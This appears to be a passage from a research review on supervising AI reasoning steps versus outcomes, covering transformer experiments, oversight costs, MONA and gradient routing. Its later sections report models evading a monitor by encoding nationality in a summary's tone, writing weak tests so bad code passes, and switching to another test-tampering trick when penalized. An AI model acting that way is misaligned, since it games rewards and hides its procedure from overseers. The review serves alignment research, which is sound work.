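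Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, independently support the first part of the argument. (They are not the Ye and colleagues who studied word problems.) In their simplified transformer, each layer can triple the distance information has travelled, so L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links. They proved that training graphs within this limit push the model towards following links, while graphs beyond it push the model towards a rule based on how many links each node has. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm when trained only on graphs within the limit. The labels were final answers throughout. An early repetition of Chen's model is limited in much the same way as a network with too few layers.

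Developers usually train looped models, which repeat the same layers, with a loss on the final answer at every step, according to *Thinking with Looped Flows* (Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Ren and Liu studied one such model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026). It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles but sometimes failed on a puzzle with a single empty cell. On hard puzzles, its error typically stayed flat for many repetitions and then suddenly dropped to zero, which Ren and Liu interpret as guessing.

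A model trained this way can still solve puzzles well. Its failures may also arise because its training blocks gradients between repetitions, so a later loss can't improve an earlier step. Chen's training didn't block these gradients. Ren and Liu removed the failures on easy puzzles by adding partly solved puzzles to the training data, without changing what the model was trained to output.

### Labels for the state reached so far

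Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, compared the two kinds of label directly on permutations of five objects. They modified a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that its middle eight layers repeated. They trained it on up to 16 moves to predict which object was in a given box, so chance accuracy was 20%. In one version, the label at repetition k was the state after k moves. As with the running-sum loss that helped with multiplication, the model could compute this target at that point.

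| Label | Repetitions in training | Accuracy on 256 moves, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer at every repetition | Varied | 21%, 21% |
| State after k moves | Varied | 75%, 30% |
| Final answer at the last repetition | One per move | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| State after k moves | One per move | 100%, 100%, 99% |

Intermediate labels did better in both pairs. All four versions rescaled the activations after each repetition to keep their size constant. Without this rescaling, accuracy was 20% or less even with intermediate labels.

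A loss on the last answer alone worked best for Chen but failed here, probably because Chen's mask already fixed how far each repetition could go, while in this model only the labels do.

The model can supply its own intermediate labels. The first k moves of a problem form a shorter problem, so Wang and colleagues used the model's answer to that problem as the label for repetition k. The best model trained this way reached 85% on 256 moves, with final answers as the only external labels. In a related permutation task, however, a model that had first learned to solve short problems in a single pass kept doing so even when given correct intermediate labels, and it failed at about 1.4 times the training length.

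On Chen's graph task, intermediate labels did not clearly help. Wang and colleagues measured how many times longer than the training paths a path could be before accuracy fell halfway to chance. Models trained on the final answer at every repetition reached 2.4, and models trained on it only at the last repetition reached 3.3, which agrees with Chen's ordering. Models trained on intermediate labels reached 3.45 without rescaling and 2.6 with it. They attribute this to graph search spreading out in parallel and having no standard intermediate state for each repetition to hold. But the set of nodes reached so far is well defined after every repetition, and researchers who train networks to imitate graph algorithms use this set as a label.

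### Hints in the CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2022) provides training data for 30 textbook algorithms. Each example includes hints, which are the states the algorithm passes through. For instance, insertion sort puts one element at a time into its place, so the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 first becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 and then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1. The hints give the current order and the two positions the algorithm is working on. Veličković and colleagues tried to make each hint predictable from the previous one in a single round of messages between nodes, so the hints label what a network can compute at each step.

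Hints did not help consistently in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023), so early demands for the answer are not the only danger. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 16 nodes and tested on inputs of 64. The paper's proposed network kept the components that normally predict hints and feed them back in, but received no hint labels. The table compares it with a standard hint-trained network and with Hint-ReLIC, a method from *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023). In addition to using hints, Hint-ReLIC trains the network to make the same next step on inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to that step.

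| Algorithm | Standard hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.95 | 99.0 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | 46.5 | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 90.7 | 95.2 |

The network without hints beat the one trained with standard hints on 14 of 18 algorithms, though this counts one sorting result four times because all sorting algorithms have the same output. Hint-ReLIC beat the network without hints on 14 of the 17 algorithms where both have scores. An extra objective that used no hints then raised the sorting score to 98.7 out of 100, the best result of all. Whether hints helped depended on the task and how training used them.

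Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that hints can hold a network back by making it imitate a sequential procedure when it could process everything in parallel. On insertion sort, their network without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps.

Later comparisons are also mixed. In *FloydNet* (2026), hints improved results on six tasks but not on most of the others. But the models with hints had only eight layers, compared with 32 to 80 for those without, because predicting hints takes more memory.

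### Correct hints that networks ignore or outgrow

A network can also learn to reach the answer early when training doesn't require it to. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort with hints and a loss on the final output. The output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss hardly changed during the 1,000 updates they plot. When they applied the output decoder to earlier steps, the decoded output was already sorted at step 4 for half of 64 test lists, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps.

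The early answers that they call a shortcut need not be guesses here. An element's place in the sorted list is one more than the number of smaller elements, and every element in this network can receive messages from all the others at once, so the network could compute each place early. The mask in Chen's model rules out this explanation.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that follows insertion sort more closely. Elements exchange messages mainly with their neighbours, and after each step the network must reduce every element's activations to one of a few predefined states. With labels only for these states and the values at each position, the network sorted no lists correctly. Adding one yes-or-no label per step, for whether the current element had reached its place, raised accuracy to 100%. Accuracy was also 100% on lists of 128 elements, although the network had trained only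 on lists of 16. Yandex Research's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* page describes an earlier method by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) that also combines predefined states with labels for each transition. The method achieved perfect test scores on several algorithms, and its design let the researchers prove that the learned algorithms were correct on any input.

Without such constraints, a network can fit every hint and still learn the wrong procedure. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained networks on breadth-first search, using the set of nodes reached so far as the hint. In six of 23 runs, the network failed on graphs that were both deep and densely linked, marking nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. All six networks had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, but 99% of those graphs were at most five links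 deep, so the hints provided almost no supervision for later steps.

They traced the error by intervening on the trained networks. Resetting the activations every four steps repaired five of the six. The trigger was an input giving each node's number of links, which was unusually high in the dense graphs. Setting this input to a typical value repaired all six. Adding 200 small dense graphs to the training data, while keeping the same kind of hint, also prevented the failure in all 23 runs.

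## What the cases imply for an oversight budget

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, because checking takes too long, costs too much or requires abilities they lack. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, treat it as the problem of getting good work from a model at the lowest labelling cost. Their example is code with subtle security flaws, for which reliable labels are so expensive that a developer can afford only a few. Help from other AI systems may not be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments with four kinds of game, in which every form of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

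### The case for supervising steps

The research organization Ought argued in 2022 that developers should supervise steps instead of outcomes where they can. Some important tasks, such as guiding policy, take so long to show results that outcome labels are scarce or unobtainable. People can judge a short step now. Ought also expected capable systems trained on outcomes to find ways to score well without doing the work well, for instance by tampering with the measurements. Supervising steps requires dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own.

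Ought acknowledged that competition may favour supervising outcomes over supervising process. A developer can start with understandable components and then train them together to raise one overall score. The score improves, but the components stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to ones trained end to end. Developers do have some reason to keep components separate, since one general component can serve many products, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to supervise the steps inside it.

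### MONA

A method from Google DeepMind limits how far outcomes can shape earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits a step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credited step i only with

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where rᵢ is its immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without observing its consequences. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A model can still learn long plans this way, but training favours those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

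In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

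Both models received the same rewards, including one for the summary. So feedback on a step did not prevent a hidden procedure when the reward for the final decision could also shape that step.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. This model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA but did worse on separate, thorough tests. A company that compared the two by measured reward would have picked the worse one, which supports Ought's worry about competition.

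MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns stored answers. It also fails if approval depends on consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model again made hidden use of nationality. MONA also limits a model's ability, because the model can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

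### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, assessed an earlier version of this idea from Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes accepts that it would keep training from gradually reinforcing small harmful actions that nobody notices. But the overseer sees only the steps that the model proposes, and the thinking behind them is hidden. If a model thinks for an hour before proposing to send an email, training rewards whatever thinking leads to approval. That includes skilful planning and predicting the overseer's reaction, and the model may also acquire long-term goals that nobody intended.

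The cases support the part of this objection about hidden thinking. Liu and colleagues' parity models gave correct running parities but apparently found them by counting, and on the longest word problems nearly a third of correct answers had invalid steps. The cases provide no evidence about long-term goals. Byrnes bases that concern on a view of how future AI will work and says it may not apply to language models.

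Byrnes also expects process-based supervision to make AI systems much less capable. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. The auditor has to recognize this as the useful question among perhaps a million similar ones, which may require knowing most of the project so far. If the system proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard to resolve an uncertainty, the auditor can't tell whether the system is really uncertain. Judging a step therefore uses more of the oversight budget as the project goes on.

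### The cases compared

The table gives one main experiment from each case, except the case on explanations and structure, which has three. The evidence column gives the strongest evidence about the model's procedure.

| Case and label | Share of examples | Labels per example | Total | Evidence | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: running sum | All | 8 | 646,400 | Attention patterns inside the model | Program |
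| Permutations: parity, before the main task | All, in that stage | Not reported | Not reported | Accuracy on longer sequences, with probes and patching on related models | Program |
| State tracking: states at random positions | All | About 10 of 100 | At least 6 million | Answers | Program |
| Parity: running parities | 25% | 50 | About 160 million | Answers and written steps | Program |
| Word problems: minimal solutions | 10% | A whole solution | About 5 million solutions | Written steps | Program |
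| Competition mathematics: score for a random token | All | 1 | About 17,000 | Answers | Another model |
| Step-level reward: correctness of steps | 1,560 solutions | About 6 | 9,856 | Written steps | People |
| Odd object: explanations | All | At least one per choice | Not reported | Unfamiliar inputs | Program |
| English questions: parse trees | One update in 20 | One tree per sentence | About 2,150 updates | Unfamiliar inputs | Program |
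| Ethical advice: reasons | All | A whole response | 3 million tokens | Unfamiliar situations | Another model, guided by a text people wrote |
| Graph search: final answer at every step | All | 5 to 8 | Not reported | Unfamiliar inputs | Program |

People labelled individual steps in only one of these experiments. Where a program supplied the labels, they cost almost nothing and researchers could use millions, so these results are better evidence about which labels work than about how few labels a person would have to provide. The two experiments with the fewest labels used models that had already trained on large amounts of text. Neither looked inside the model, so they provide the weakest evidence about which algorithm the model learned.

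### The cost of labels

A simple estimate of the cost of process supervision is

N × f × k × c + V,

where N is the number of examples, f is the share that get labels, k is the number of labels on each of those, c is the price of a label, and V is the cost of checking whether the model's procedure changed. V can be large, since it covers several training runs with the labels, several without, and a set of unfamiliar test problems.

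Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems with 64 steps each. Judging or writing one step takes a person a minute and costs $0.50. A program checks final answers at no cost. The model gets half the problems wrong, and in each of these its first mistake is equally likely to be at any step. To check the procedure, the developer trains ten models at $1,500 each and spends $5,000 on harder problems, so V is $20,000.

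| Plan | N × f × k × c | Labels | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every step | 10,000 × 100% × 64 × $0.50 | $320,000 | $340,000 |
| Search each wrong solution for a mistake, judging chosen steps on their own | 10,000 × 50% × 6 × $0.50 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Read each wrong solution up to its first mistake | 10,000 × 50% × 32.5 × $0.50 | $81,250 | $101,250 |
| Write worked solutions for 5% of problems, then reward right answers | 10,000 × 5% × 64 × $0.50 | $16,000 | $36,000 |

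This is the same binary search as in state tracking, so finding the first mistake in 64 steps takes six labels. Rajaraman and colleagues' method can save far more on long problems. But binary search saves work only if a person can judge the state after 32 steps without working through them. If they can't, the search takes about 43 steps of work on average, while reading from the beginning and stopping at the first mistake takes 32.5. Both ways of checking also ignore faulty steps in solutions with right answers.

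Whether worked solutions are enough depends on the model's earlier training. Llama improved on school problems after fine-tuning on fewer than 200 worked solutions, but parity models that started from random weights were unreliable even with 256,000. Writing that many 64-step solutions by hand would cost about $8.2 million. Rewarding answers also doesn't preserve the written procedure. Under such rewards, Llama's solutions eventually stopped resembling the ones it had learned from.

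If the developer has to choose the checkpoints in advance, *The Critical Horizon* offers a rule for spacing them. An early mistake changes the chances of success, but every later step blurs the difference. If each step multiplies the remaining signal by η, then n final outcomes can reveal the quality of a step only if it lies within about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end, where Δ² is the initial strength of the signal. With 10,000 outcomes, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is 47 steps, so a process with 50 steps needs at least one check along the way. Ten times as many outcomes would extend the limit by only 14 steps. Jia and colleagues' more favourable result for outcome labels does not apply here, because its coverage condition fails.

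Evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally. Otherwise, checks should be closer together where the steps blur it more. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process. Rajaraman and colleagues' method avoids this only by assuming that every step follows the same rule.

### Cheap labels and expensive labels

Mallen and Belrose tested how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, correct ones. A small model supplied the cheap labels at a notional $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1 each. They trained Llama-3 8B on questions with two possible answers, using the cheap labels first and then the correct ones.

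| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap share of labels | Cheap share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a small budget, while buying only correct ones worked best with a large budget. With a medium budget, it was best to train first on cheap labels, which taught the model roughly what to do, and then on correct ones to improve it. Putting two worked examples in each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same cost. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o mini (2024) reached 92% on a general knowledge test with ten examples, the fewest its developer's fine-tuning service allowed.

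These labels were answers, so the experiment doesn't show how to divide a budget between steps and outcomes. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, come closer. In their model, a detailed label scores a response on K criteria, a cheap label gives only a weighted average, and the aim is to predict all K scores. If the weights are known, cheap labels are worth buying only if

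(detailed price / cheap price) × (detailed noise / cheap noise) × Σwᵢ² > K,

where noise means the variance of the errors and wᵢ is the weight on criterion i. With five equally weighted criteria and equal noise, a cheap label has to cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as a detailed one. Even if cheap labels were free, they could reduce the cost of a given accuracy by at most a fifth, because an average carries no information about the other four ways in which the scores can vary.

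Unknown weights make cheap labels even less useful. If each response has 20 measured features, the required price ratio rises from 25 to about 31, and the maximum saving falls from 20% to 16%. The model is linear, so these figures won't carry over directly to language models, but learning about steps from outcomes poses a similar problem.

Choosing which examples to label can help too. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics by treating each model's most common answer to a problem as correct. Performance improved, then collapsed as the models reinforced their own mistakes. To prevent this, the researchers trained a small network to predict which of these answers were wrong and which corrections would change the training signal most. They used its predictions to choose 20% of the problems to label with correct answers, and left out other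 problems where the model's answer looked unreliable. Performance then came much closer to that of models trained with correct answers to every problem.

The savings can also be modest. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) studied how to divide human checks among tasks when the aim is to estimate a quantity rather than train a model. Directing checks to the tasks where they were most useful saved at most 22.7% of human labels in one comparison and 4.5% in another.

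### Labels that decide which weights change

Gradient routing uses scarce labels to control where in a network learning happens. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in a small grid world to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainer could identify the object the agent reached only if that object's square was under oversight, and the agent could see in advance which squares were. With ordinary rewards and penalties, the agent learned to avoid ghosts that were under oversight and to approach nearby ghosts that were not.

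In the routed version, the agent had two subnetworks. Under oversight, training updated only the diamond subnetwork when the agent reached a diamond, and only the other when it reached a ghost. Episodes without oversight could update both. After training, the researchers used the diamond subnetwork alone. With oversight of 5% of the squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. It also beat them at 1%. Over 328 million training steps, though, even 1% probably meant around 100,000 labels or more.

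The likely explanation is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. A subnetwork that has learned a behaviour from labelled examples also becomes active on similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, the number game used in the experiments on reasoning habits. The model also had to return the code that tested its answer, so it could cheat by changing the test. A monitor detected only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passed.

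When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it but learned to delete a rule from the test instead, in about 26% of its solutions. They then used the same monitor without changing the reward, adding two groups of neurons to the model and letting flagged solutions update only one group, which they removed after training. Before the removal, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its solutions. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they ignored the monitor and updated both groups on every solution, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the removal.

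The monitor's verdict did not affect the reward, so training gave no advantage to cheating that the monitor missed. But Ward and colleagues also had to train the remaining neurons on separate coding problems where cheating was impossible.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used routing to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, routing removed more biology than filtering out the relevant articles did, but training took about 6% more computation. In other experiments, as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge from unlabelled text leaked into the rest of the network.

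If deleting part of a network makes a behaviour disappear, that is more direct evidence about the behaviour's mechanism than most of the cases provide. It shows which part the behaviour depends on, but not which algorithm that part carries out. Labels for unwanted behaviour are also easier to supply than correct intermediate values, because a person or monitor only has to recognize some examples.

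### When nobody knows the right intermediate step

In most of the cases, the experimenters already knew a correct procedure and could write a program to supply its intermediate values. People who oversee superhuman work may not know those values. Supervising the wrong values could hurt performance even if every label is correct. For example, the parity stage steered permutation models towards the algorithm that generalized worse, and repeating the final answer at every step made graph search worse.

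Bai and colleagues chose the running sum after studying a model that had already learned to multiply, so interpretability might help overseers find a useful quantity to supervise. But that model had learned from complete written solutions. To use the same approach on superhuman work, researchers would first need a model that had learned a good procedure, and they would have to recognize it as good.

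Another option is to break the work into subtasks that people can judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people handle only the subtasks where a model has low confidence. This saves labour, but it relies on the model's confidence being a good predictor of its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks identified what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. This is a serious failure for safety, because every subtask can get a sensible answer without anyone determining whether the assistant is being deceptive.

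A developer could also train a model on easier problems that people can check and hope it does equally well on harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that this transfer is limited, and that training only on hard problems doesn't reliably help with easy ones either. In the cases on state tracking and addition, transfer to problems longer than those in training was also limited.

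It is also hard to know whether the transfer has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers could validate an easier training task by improving their ability to evaluate the hard one. They lack that ability, so the plan still requires scalable oversight.

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments from people with narrow expertise to estimate a model's accuracy and to improve an AI system automatically. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If a model chooses the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%. Each judgment provides only about 0.4 bits of information, compared with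 2 bits for the right answer, and the accuracy calculation needs a fixed list of options, which open-ended research doesn't provide.

Some methods use no human labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites one that chooses logically consistent labels that a language model can predict from one another. On small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and Wang, Lu and colleagues' remedy relied on correct answers for a fifth of the problems. People may be unable to supply correct answers for superhuman work.
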